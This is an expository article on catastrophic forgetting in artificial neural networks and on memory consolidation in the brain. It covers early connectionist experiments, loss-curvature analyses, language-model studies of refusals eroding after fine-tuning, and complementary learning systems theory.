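# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and memory consolidation in brains

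## What are catastrophic forgetting and memory consolidation?

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. Memory consolidation is the set of processes that make a new memory in a brain more stable. Both bear on the puzzle of how values survive new learning. A person can train for a new profession and keep much the same conscience, but a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may refuse fewer of them after extra training on harmless mathematics problems.

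Both halves of the puzzle have numbers behind them. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, followed 39 trainees of an English police force who had come from sales, office work, the professions and other jobs. The trainees rated their values in the second week of the course and again nine months later, after they had done police work on the street. None of the ten values on the questionnaire had shifted significantly on average. The sample was small enough to miss a modest shift, and the recruits had arrived with values that already suited the police, so the course had less to change than one might think. (Polish migrants to Britain, whose whole surroundings changed, showed clearer movement.)

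Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests. They then trained it on 5,000 harmless mathematics word problems, and the share of harmful test requests it fulfilled rose to 66%. When they used sentences from film reviews instead, the share was only 6.2%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety from the same kind of mathematics training in two newer small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

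These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan argues that catastrophic forgetting has become less of a problem, partly because large models have more capacity, which reduces interference. Chan still lists the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as a current problem.

### How a network stores what it learns

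An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The weights hold what the network has learned. The language model LLaMA2-7B has about seven billion of them.

A network's error in training is measured by the loss, a single number that grows as its outputs on the training examples get worse. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then adjusts that weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step changes a weight *w* by −η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Forgetting arises because L covers only the examples in the current training data.

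The other cause of forgetting is that networks use distributed representations. Each fact is stored across many weights, and each weight helps store many facts. This helps a network generalize to cases outside its training data, but adjusting the weights to learn one fact can disrupt others.

Developers build a language model, a network that predicts text, in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large part of the internet. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which answers that score well become more likely. This is where a model usually acquires habits such as declining to help with a crime. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually narrower set of data, often for a customer who wants the model to do one job well. (Engineers sometimes use the word for post-training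 too.)

Catastrophic forgetting happens during training, when a network's weights change. Ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't change its weights. The chatbot can use what someone told it a minute ago because those words are still part of its input, and it loses the information once they are removed.

### Forgetting and its opposite

Forgetting in neural networks is called "catastrophic" by comparison with forgetting in people. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989 trained simple networks on one set of material and then on another. The networks lost the earlier material after even a little training on the new, and lost far more of it than people do. The same network can learn both sets if its training mixes them, a procedure known as interleaved learning,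 so the forgetting was not caused by a lack of capacity.

Alssum and colleagues apply the idea to refusals by treating safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. They add that if the customer's data contain harmful answers, the model also learns the opposite of what its safety training taught, so "forgetting" describes only part of the change.

A network that never changed its weights would forget nothing, but it couldn't learn. This conflict between keeping old learning and taking in new is called the stability–plasticity trade-off, and it applies to brains as well as machines. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes both extremes. Too much plasticity means that new learning keeps wiping out the old, while too much stability leads to entrenchment, in which early learning sets so firmly that later material is hard to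 learn. Adults, for instance, process words they learned early in childhood faster and more accurately than words they learned later. In Mermillod and colleagues' simulations, networks forgot much less catastrophically once their early learning had become entrenched. A system may therefore keep old learning either because something protects it or because the system has become hard to teach.

### The two meanings of consolidation

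Brains face the same trade-off. Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Experience can change a synapse's strength, which is the brain's closest equivalent to a weight in a neural network. The hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles perception, language and reasoning and holds much of a person's general knowledge. The hippocampus links the scattered neocortical neurons that were active during an event and afterwards serves as an index to them. This account of the hippocampus is common to the theories that Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) review in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*.

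*Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of consolidation to Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who in 1900 studied how learning one list of nonsense syllables interferes with memory for another. They concluded that a physiological process continues to strengthen the associations after learning stops. In the early experiments, new material impaired memory only if it came within minutes of the original learning.

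Researchers then found that some patients with damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it had lost memories from roughly the last three to eleven years but kept older ones. A process that finishes in minutes cannot explain the loss of years of memories, so, according to Moscovitch and Gilboa, researchers proposed two processes, both of which are still called "consolidation".

Synaptic consolidation happens within and around individual synapses. Learning sets off a chain of chemical events that makes a change in a synapse's strength harder to undo, and the main part of this process ends within hours. Chen and colleagues describe the standard laboratory case, long-term potentiation, in which an experimenter stimulates one neuron and records the response in the next. After the right kind of stimulation, the same input produces a larger response, and the increase can last from hours to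 weeks.

Systems consolidation changes which parts of the brain a memory depends on. In the traditional account, remembering an event requires the hippocampus at first, but over years or even decades, connections within the neocortex grow strong enough to retrieve the memory without it. Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory explains why a brain might need both a fast and a slow learning system for this. Moscovitch and Gilboa doubt the traditional account, arguing that richly detailed memories continue to need the hippocampus however old they are. They would replace the term "systems consolidation" with "memory systems reorganization".

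Neither process makes a memory permanently stable, since experiments on reconsolidation show that a consolidated memory can become vulnerable to disruption again. In theory, the two share a purpose. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* treats both as ways for a brain to keep learning without corrupting what it has stored. Systems consolidation is a theory about declarative memory, the memory of events and facts, and the theory does not establish whether a value is that kind of memory.

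### What counts as a value, and what as a disposition

*Understanding values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), defines values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about goals worth pursuing. Unlike attitudes to particular things, values apply across situations, and they serve as standards for judging actions and people. Schwartz's theory lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Almost everyone recognizes all ten, but people rank them differently, and the ranking guides what they do when two values conflict.

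Questionnaires are therefore designed to measure the ranking. The police trainees filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, which lists items such as authority ("the right to lead or command"). They rated each item's importance as a guiding principle in their lives from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Bardi and colleagues then subtracted each trainee's average rating from that trainee's scores, so a positive number means that the trainee rated the item above their own average. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. It describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much they resemble that person. *Beyond stone and timber* quotes an item that begins "Being very successful is important to them".

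In such data, "stable" can mean that a group's average stays the same or that individuals keep their positions relative to one another. The police trainees' average security score did not change significantly, but the correlation between their first and second scores was only 0.12. Bardi and colleagues suggest that some trainees had come to care more about security and others less, which would cancel out in the average.

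"Disposition", meaning a stable tendency in behaviour, is the safer word for a language model because it leaves open whether the model holds values as people do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measure dispositions such as empathy and impulsiveness with about 2,300 scenarios in which a user wants advice and has two possible courses of action. The model answers each scenario 20 times in its own words, a second model sorts the answers, and the score is the share that favours one course.

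To test refusal, Alssum and colleagues similarly gave a model three collections of harmful requests and used a separate judge model to decide which replies were unsafe. The share of unsafe replies is the harmful-compliance rate, which researchers usually call the attack success rate. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so the team also counted over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

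Giving people and models the same questionnaire may be a poor way to compare them. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) objects that surveys like Schwartz's presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and it instead studies traits that show in a model's text. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the values of eight open models by questionnaire and then by the probability each model assigned to various replies to real users' questions. Two versions of the questionnaire agreed well with each other (an average rank correlation of 0.74), but neither agreed much with the replies (about 0.3). This is probably because the items reveal what they measure, so a model can recognize "benevolence" and produce the approved answer. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the models became less consistent.

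People are not fully consistent either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire and a set of everyday dilemmas. The correlation between professed values and choices was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models. Each correlation compares profiles of just ten values, so the difference between the two is weak evidence. Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers predict which replies they recognize as close to their own thinking. That is compatible with a correlation of 0.41, since questionnaire answers can have some predictive value without closely matching people's choices.

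*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a system's behaviour in a sample of conditions is not enough to identify the disposition behind it. For example, a model that stops refusing test requests may have lost the tendency to refuse, or may still have it in a form that those requests no longer trigger.

The police figures and the 66% can't be compared directly, because the first measure how people rank ten priorities when asked and the second measures how often a model does one particular thing. A fair comparison would use the same behavioural measure for people and models, before and after they learn something new. Huang and colleagues come closest, since they gave both groups the same tasks, but they took only one set of measurements and did not retrain either group.

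### The argument in four premises

Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a "web of beliefs", in which experience touches the edges and the rules of logic sit at the centre. Chan also puts fundamental values at the centre, where people hold on to them more tightly, and suggests that the brain's ways of updating some things slowly and others fast might inspire better training for models. The following version of the argument is more explicit than Chan's and stronger than anything Chan asserts.

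1. Human values survive new learning.
2. The trained dispositions of language models do not.
3. Brains have mechanisms that protect old learning, such as systems and synaptic consolidation, and language models lack them.
4. Those mechanisms account for the difference.

The first two premises are claims about what happens, and better measurement could settle them. Testing the premise about mechanisms requires comparing how brains and models work. The last premise is a causal claim that does not follow from the others, since brains could have all the protection that neuroscientists describe while something else kept values in place. It is also the premise with practical consequences, because if consolidation is what preserves a conscience, engineers who build a working counterpart into training should get models whose dispositions last.

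## Why does a new task erase what a network had learned?

### The founding experiments

In their first experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 single-digit "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 "twos" sums, such as 2+7 and 5+2, and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five rounds of training on the twos, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round the network got none right. Two sums, 1+2 and 2+1, belonged to both sets, and the network got worse even at these in the first rounds, although it was still being trained on them.

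Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning when both share one set of weights, but they tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

The second experiment allowed a comparison with people. In 1959 the psychologists Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (such as "dax" with "regal"), and then to learn the same syllables with new adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task, with an extra input to mark which list they were testing. Davis and Gaskell (2009) report in *A complementary systems account of word learning* that people typically lose a moderate part of the first list, whereas the network lost essentially all of it. When asked for an answer from the first list, it tended to give one from the second. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden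 units (the units between input and output) and the learning rate, freezing some of the weights, and training for longer on the first list, but only mixing the two lists in training prevented the forgetting.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested a different ability, telling studied items from new ones. The networks learned to reproduce each input as their output, so a close match between the two could count as recognition. Ratcliff presented the items one after another, as an experimenter would with people, and the networks quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. They also failed to get steadily better at separating studied items from new ones, and in some cases got worse the more they learned. Overwriting does not explain this second failure. As French explains, a network that has learned to copy enough patterns can copy almost anything,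 so every item looks familiar.

Both papers counted against networks as models of human memory. French compares the limitation they suggested to the one that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had demonstrated twenty years earlier for the perceptron, a very simple early network. The experiments support a narrower conclusion. If a network with one set of shared weights forgets this badly when it learns one thing after another, and people don't, then human memory can't consist only of such a network trained that way. Other models that also spread each item over many units, such as sparse distributed memory, forget gradually.

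The scoring was strict, too. A network had "forgotten" an item unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured instead how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often it needed very little time, so some trace must have survived. Later researchers found cases with no such savings. (Whether a language model's lost refusals are erased or merely hidden is a modern version of the same question.)

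French attributed the forgetting to overlap, meaning that too many of the same hidden units respond to different items. French reduced the overlap by making only a few hidden units respond strongly to each item. The networks then forgot much less, as long as they didn't have too many patterns to learn, but this sparse coding also made them worse at handling new examples.

### A network with two weights

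The effect appears even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the output is *w*₁·*x*₁ + *w*₂·*x*₂, where the *x*s are inputs and the *w*s are weights. Task A is to turn the input (1, 1) into 1. If both weights start at zero, training gives them equal corrections and ends at (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task. Task B is to turn the input (1, 0) into 0.

The loss on each task is half the squared error. On task B the second input is zero, so *w*₂ does not affect the output and the loss is ½*w*₁². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of training on B removes a tenth of *w*₁, which goes from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405, and on towards zero. *w*₂ does not change, so the network ends at (0, 0.5). B is solved, but the network's output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

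When the two tasks are mixed, the loss is ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² + ½*w*₁². The first step is the same as before, because the network makes no error on A yet. It lowers *w*₁ to 0.45 and the output on A to 0.95. From then on, A's error raises both weights, while B's error lowers only *w*₁. Training therefore settles at (0, 1), which solves both tasks exactly.

The network had the capacity for both tasks, and the order of training caused the forgetting. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 solves A, so the network could have moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) through such pairs without changing A's output. Training on B alone can't find this route, because B's examples contain no information about *w*₂.

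Researchers call the conflict between the two tasks gradient interference. A task's gradient is the list of slopes of its loss, one for each weight, and the usual measure of conflict is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. After one step of training on B, A's gradient is (−0.05, −0.05) and B's is (0.45, 0). Their cosine is −0.71, so a small step down B's gradient raises A's loss.

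Before that first step, though, the gradient of A's loss is exactly zero because the network is at a solution to A. A calculation using only the gradient would therefore miss the forgetting, which comes from the curvature of the loss.

### Why small changes can do so much damage

Let Δ be the list of changes that training on the new task makes to the weights. Near a solution to A, the rise in A's loss is approximately

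½ΔᵀHΔ,

where H, the curvature matrix or Hessian, holds the second derivatives of A's loss. It records how sharply the loss bends as each pair of weights changes. In the two-weight network every entry of H is 1, and ΔᵀHΔ works out as (Δ₁ + Δ₂)². Training on B changes the weights by (−0.5, 0), so the formula gives ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. That is exactly A's loss when its output is 0.5. A change of (−0.5, +0.5), which leads to the mixed solution, gives zero. Task A is sensitive to the two weights rising or falling together and indifferent to one replacing the other.

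A deep network has millions or billions of weights, but its loss on an old task usually curves sharply in only a tiny fraction of the possible directions, so one would expect a new task's update to miss nearly all of those sharp directions. In 1999, French inferred from catastrophic forgetting that there must be "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights does great harm. The evidence was indirect, since it came from a tiny network whose learning time varied greatly with its starting weights.

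Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how much of a new task's update falls in the directions that most affect the old task. They trained three kinds of image network on one group of photographs from a standard collection, calculated the curvature of the loss on that group, and then began training on a second group. Nearly 10% of the update, by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where that loss curved most sharply, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. The pattern held even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of written sentences.

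To express this as a single number, Peng and colleagues compare the damage from an update with the average damage from random changes of the same length:

α = *n* · ΔᵀHΔ / (tr H · ‖Δ‖²).

Here *n* is the number of weights, tr H is the sum of the curvature matrix's diagonal and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update. A value of 1 means that the new task does no more harm than a random change of the same size would on average. The two-weight network scores exactly 1 (2 × 0.25 divided by 2 × 0.25). In the deep networks α was around 1,000, and random changes of the same size caused hardly any forgetting.

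The data can't fully explain why the changes made in training on one task align with the weak points of another, because this alignment grew when Peng and colleagues made a network deeper without changing the data. Only the weights carry over from the old task to the new one.

One explanation is that training on the old task leaves each layer "low-rank", meaning it passes on a few combinations of signals strongly and almost blocks the others. When the new task begins, the update to a weight in a middle layer depends on the input, which has come forward through the earlier layers, and the error, which has come back through the later ones. Because the old task shaped those layers, only the combinations it used get through at full strength, so the largest changes fall on the connections that the old task relies on most. Each extra layer filters the signals again and concentrates the changes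 further.

A single-layer network has no layers before or after its weights to do this filtering, so the two-weight example lacks the effect. Adding a second layer is enough to produce it. Conclusions from single-layer networks, where forgetting depends mainly on how the two datasets relate, may therefore not apply to deep networks.

The proof covers less than the experiments do. It applies to the first step of training, in deep networks whose layers only multiply and add, on a new task made by randomly rotating the old task's inputs. It is still unknown how the alignment arises in ordinary networks, whose units respond non-linearly. The curvature formula also doesn't account for all the forgetting that Peng and colleagues measured, especially after the first steps, because it is only an approximation near the old solution.

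An intervention by Peng and colleagues supports the idea that alignment causes forgetting. Earlier methods remove the part of each update that would change a layer's response to old inputs, but this restricts only the forward signal. With one such method, a network that learned ten groups of photographs in turn still lost an average of 8.4 percentage points of accuracy on the earlier groups. When the researchers added a matching restriction for the backward signal, the average drop was 1.4 points, though accuracy on each group immediately after training also fell, from 89.6% to 87.9%. The updates hadn't become smaller and the old tasks' losses hadn't become flatter, so the improvement came from the direction of the updates.

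Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, examine the same damage inside the network. They treat a network's knowledge as a set of features, directions in its internal activity that represent things such as a wheel or a patch of fur. New training can shrink a feature's share of a layer's capacity. It can also leave the feature in place but disrupt its readout, so that later layers no longer respond to it properly. In their simplified model, too, depth made forgetting worse. They then applied the same analysis to an image network trained on groups of photographs in sequence.

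### Where forgetting happens in a language model

Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, reports on much larger models. Three are open (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1) and three are closed (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Imanov describes twelve sequences of four to six tasks each, some within one domain and others moving between domains, such as from writing code to medical diagnosis. Maverick's accuracy on its first task fell from 89.3% to 67.2% after it learned three similar tasks.

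Imanov attributes the forgetting to three changes. The first is in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier word counts when the model processes the current one. Between 15% and 23% of the attention heads, the separate units that do this, changed severely. Freezing the attention weights reduced forgetting by 64%, compared with 8% for freezing the output layers. The second change is drift in the middle layers, where the similarity between a model's internal responses before and after training fell by 0.32 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third is that the old task's loss flattened, with its sharpest curvature dropping from 147 to 34 after three more tasks. Gradient interference accompanied these changes. Models forgot 2.4 times as fast when the cosine between the new and old tasks' gradients was below −0.3 as when it was clearly positive.

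These numbers are weak evidence. Imanov had access to the closed models only through their makers' fine-tuning services, which would not normally let a customer freeze the attention weights or inspect gradients, yet the paper reports the freezing result for "all model scales". The abstract puts the largest model at 1.5 trillion weights, but the discussion gives 400 billion as the upper limit and calls for tests of the largest closed models. The paper also reports that forgetting was worst for the least similar tasks, then two paragraphs later reports a strong correlation in the opposite direction. Even if the results are right, they cover only short sequences of tasks with clear boundaries between them, and only training on example answers.

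The result for output layers is also hard to reconcile with *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which traces forgetting to the output layer. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output layer holds a row of weights for each one. To predict the next token, the model compares its internal state with every row. *A Deafening Silence* tested models of up to 1.4 billion weights by training them on new text while freezing different parts in turn. Forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text, and the new learning took place elsewhere.

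This is surprising, because in the two-weight network the weight that B never used did not change. The likely reason is Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, plus a small constant called ε, so a weight whose gradients are always tiny can still receive updates of ordinary size. The team shrank these updates by raising ε for the output layer alone. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven setups without hurting the new learning, but an eighth setup was unstable. Repairing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5%.

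Imanov trained models on particular tasks, whereas *A Deafening Silence* trained them on a new body of text, in one case Korean, so the two papers could in principle both be right about where forgetting happens. But the remedy in *A Deafening Silence* changes only one line of code, and anyone with an open model can check it.

### What pretraining, size and smaller updates change

The networks of 1989 started from random weights, unlike people learning a new task or language models being fine-tuned. In the early 1990s Hetherington first trained a network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence, a technique that *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes. French reports that catastrophic interference disappeared in such experiments. This happens because a new item that follows patterns the network already knows produces only a small error,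 which changes the weights only slightly. In the two-weight network, earlier practice on a mixture like A and B would have left the weights at (0, 1), and training on B would then have changed nothing.

That protection depends on the new material resembling the old. It is much weaker when new data require answers that conflict with what the network has learned, as when the same nonsense syllable is paired with a second adjective.

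Similarly, extra capacity reduces forgetting when it lets the tasks share a smaller fraction of the weights, but adding units doesn't guarantee that. This could explain why Stephanie Chan finds that extra capacity reduces interference, while more hidden units made no useful difference in the early experiments. A wider version of the two-weight network shows both results. Task A now has *n* inputs, all equal to 1, and training sets every weight to 1/*n*. If task B uses only one of those inputs, training on B lowers A's output to 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 with two weights but 0.99 with a hundred. If B uses half of the inputs, A's output falls to 0.5 however many weights there are.

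How a network grows also matters. Peng and colleagues and Masip and colleagues both found that depth made forgetting worse. *A Deafening Silence* found enough forgetting to be worth removing in language models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The problem therefore doesn't vanish within this range, though the leading models of 2026 are far larger.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, the correction might be the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. That leaves about 65,000 numbers to train instead of nearly 17 million. The correction can change the layer in only eight independent directions, which limits the damage, but nothing in the method keeps those eight away from the few directions the old task depends on. If Peng and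 colleagues are right that a new task's gradients concentrate in those few, LoRA could well make its changes there.

Forgetting also depends on which parts of the model stay frozen. When *A Deafening Silence* used LoRA but trained the output layer in full, forgetting rose 23-fold. Raising ε for that layer prevented most of the increase.

The kind of training may matter as much as the number of weights it changes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers written by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has produced itself. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* measures how much each method degrades particular circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a computation, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights. Reinforcement learning preserved the circuits better. The comparison rests on the theory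 that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original policy, the probabilities it gives to different answers.

Closeness in that sense is different from closeness in the weights. In the two-weight network, the solution that forgets A, (0, 0.5), is 0.5 from the starting point, while the solution that keeps A, (0, 1), is 0.71 away. Stopping the training on B halfway, at (0.25, 0.5), would keep the weights even closer to the starting point, but the network would be wrong on both tasks.

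## How do the hippocampus and neocortex divide the work of learning?

In the early networks, only mixing old material with new prevented catastrophic forgetting. An animal often has no time for this. After meeting a lion at a watering hole, it must learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland use this example in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016) to show the limits of a slow learner. They add that if a network learned about the lion quickly, by making large changes to its weights, it could lose what it had learned about less dangerous animals.

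Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory holds that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, then repeatedly replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly.

### From a single experience to lasting knowledge

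In one of the paper's examples, a person watched on television as Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon, during a family reunion for a grandfather's 70th birthday. The scene set off a pattern of activity across many parts of the neocortex. The synapses between the active neurons changed slightly, but far too little to bring the scene back later.

A compressed version of the pattern also reached the hippocampus, where a small set of neurons responded to that particular combination of sights, sounds and people. The synapses among these neurons changed a lot, storing the event at once.

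Later, a reminder can reactivate part of the hippocampal pattern, which then reactivates the rest. Connections back to the neocortex reinstate something like the original activity there, and the person remembers the scene. The theory assumes that reinstatement also happens without a reminder, during rest and sleep. Each reinstatement changes the neocortical synapses a little more, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

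Which details survive depends on what the reinstatements have in common. Someone who recalls Armstrong's words in many settings, but rarely thinks of the party, ends up knowing the words but not where they first heard them. Meanwhile, the hippocampal trace fades, so any details the neocortex hasn't learned in time are lost.

### Why the neocortex should learn slowly

If lasting knowledge ends up in the neocortex, why doesn't the brain store it there directly? McClelland and colleagues' answer is that general knowledge is a kind of average over many experiences, and fast learning gives a poor average. One simple learning rule moves an estimate *w* part of the way towards each new observation *x*:

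*w*(new) = *w* + ε(*x* − *w*),

where ε is the learning rate. Suppose *w* is a child's estimate of how likely a dog is to be friendly, and it stands at 0.95. An aggressive dog counts as *x* = 0. With ε = 1, a single encounter resets the estimate to 0 and wipes out everything the child had learned from earlier dogs. With ε = 0.01, the estimate falls only to about 0.94.

In networks with several layers, slow learning also helps because the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

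The ideal learning rate also falls with experience. To keep an exact running average, a learner should move its estimate a tenth of the way toward the tenth observation and a thousandth of the way toward the thousandth. McClelland and colleagues therefore suggested that the neocortex may learn faster in childhood than in later life, although they had little direct evidence for this. If they are right, adults would retain some memories because their neocortex has become slow to change, regardless of what the hippocampus does.

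### Teaching a network about penguins

The 1995 paper tests the argument on a network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. Given a thing and a relation, the network completes the sentence. For "robin can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move" and "fly". The training material covered two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers, along with the categories they belong to. During 500 rounds of interleaved training, the network's representations first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. When the fact that a sparrow is a bird was then mixed into the old material, the network learned it and also gave the sparrow the other properties shared by the birds in its earlier training.

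The researchers then added a penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. They presented the penguin facts either repeatedly on their own (focused learning) or interleaved with everything the network had learned before, using the same learning rate in both cases.

The network learned the penguin facts faster with focused learning, but its answers about other things changed too. For all animals, and to a lesser extent for plants, the answers shifted towards swimming and away from flying. This slightly improved the answers about fish, which have the same abilities as the penguin, and made the answers about birds much worse. Interleaved learning needed many more presentations but disturbed the old knowledge only slightly at most. Even focused learning did less damage than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments.

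The overlap between patterns that let the network generalize from robins to sparrows also let learning about the penguin disturb the network's answers about robins. French found the same trade-off with sparse coding.

### How the hippocampus keeps similar events apart

In CLS theory, the neocortex has this overlap, while the hippocampus keeps its patterns apart through pattern separation, which turns similar inputs into less similar patterns of activity. Suppose five input neurons stand for café, soup, salad, cousin and neighbour, and each of the ten neurons in the next layer responds only when a particular pair of inputs is active. Having soup at a café with a cousin and having soup there with a neighbour share two of their three inputs. Each lunch activates three pair neurons, but only the one for café and soup responds to both. The overlap has fallen from two thirds to one third, as in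 an illustration by Kumaran and colleagues. If each neuron in the next layer instead needed a particular set of three active inputs, the two lunches would have no overlap there.

Pattern completion recovers a whole pattern from a fragment. During the first lunch, the connections among its three pair neurons grow stronger. If the person later sees the cousin in the café, the neuron for café and cousin fires and activates the other two, so the person remembers the soup. Café and soup alone would be a poor cue because both lunches activate the neuron for that pair.

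Kumaran and colleagues attribute separation mainly to the hippocampus's dentate gyrus, and completion to its neighbour, CA3. In rodents, about 200,000 neurons in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, send signals to about a million in the dentate gyrus. Only 0.5% to 1% of the dentate gyrus neurons are active at a time, compared with an estimated 7% to 10% in the entorhinal cortex. If 1% of neurons are active in each of two random patterns, the patterns share on average only 1% of their active neurons. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, also cite sparse firing to support the idea that the hippocampus uses distinct representations.

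The hippocampus and neocortex divide the work less cleanly than the original theory suggested. People who learn that A goes with B, and B with C, can often link A with C in the same session, and the hippocampus contributes to this. It shouldn't be able to if it only stores events separately. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the traces stay separate but can become active together. A and C each activate a trace containing B, and the two traces then increase each other's activity. In rival models, the hippocampus combines the pairs during learning. Researchers haven't yet determined experimentally which explanation is right.

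### The evidence from amnesia

The theory predicts that losing the hippocampus will damage recent memories more than remote ones, because the neocortex has had less time to absorb the recent ones. Neurologists call this pattern temporally graded retrograde amnesia. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of both hippocampi and the surrounding tissue from a patient known as H.M. Afterwards, H.M. had profound difficulty forming new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the period before the operation, about three years by one estimate, but older memories seemed intact. He could still learn new skills, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

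A gradient alone doesn't prove that memories become independent of the hippocampus. The brain might make two copies of each memory from the start, a short-lived one in the hippocampus and a longer-lasting one elsewhere. Losing the hippocampus would then matter less as its copy decayed. But this account can't explain why an animal would remember an older experience better than a newer one after surgery.

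McClelland and colleagues describe three animal experiments with that result. In one, Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with an electric shock in an unfamiliar chamber. They damaged each rat's hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later and returned the rat to the chamber a week after surgery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber, and rats that had surgery later showed more. The damage did not affect their fear of the tone.

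In another of the experiments, monkeys learned which object in each of 100 pairs hid food. Those that then lost the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex chose correctly a little over 60% of the time for pairs learned about a week before surgery, and about 70% for pairs learned 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%. Monkeys with an intact hippocampus scored about 80% on the recent pairs and 70% on the older ones, so the loss made no measurable difference to memory for the older pairs.

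McClelland and colleagues express the process in two equations. The hippocampal trace, *H*, starts at strength *H*₀ and fades at a daily rate *d*:

*H* = *H*₀e^(−*dt*).

Here *t* is the time in days. The neocortical trace, *N*, gains from each reinstatement and slowly decays:

daily change in *N* = *CH*(1 − *N*) − *fN*.

*C* combines the rate of reinstatement with the neocortical learning rate, and *f* is the rate of neocortical forgetting. For the frightened rats, the fitted values are *H*₀ = 0.8, *d* = 0.05, *C* = 0.04 and *f* = 0.011, with *N* starting at 0.03. After one day *N* is about 0.06, so a rat that loses its hippocampus then has almost no memory left. After 28 days *N* is about a third, while *H* has fallen to 0.2.

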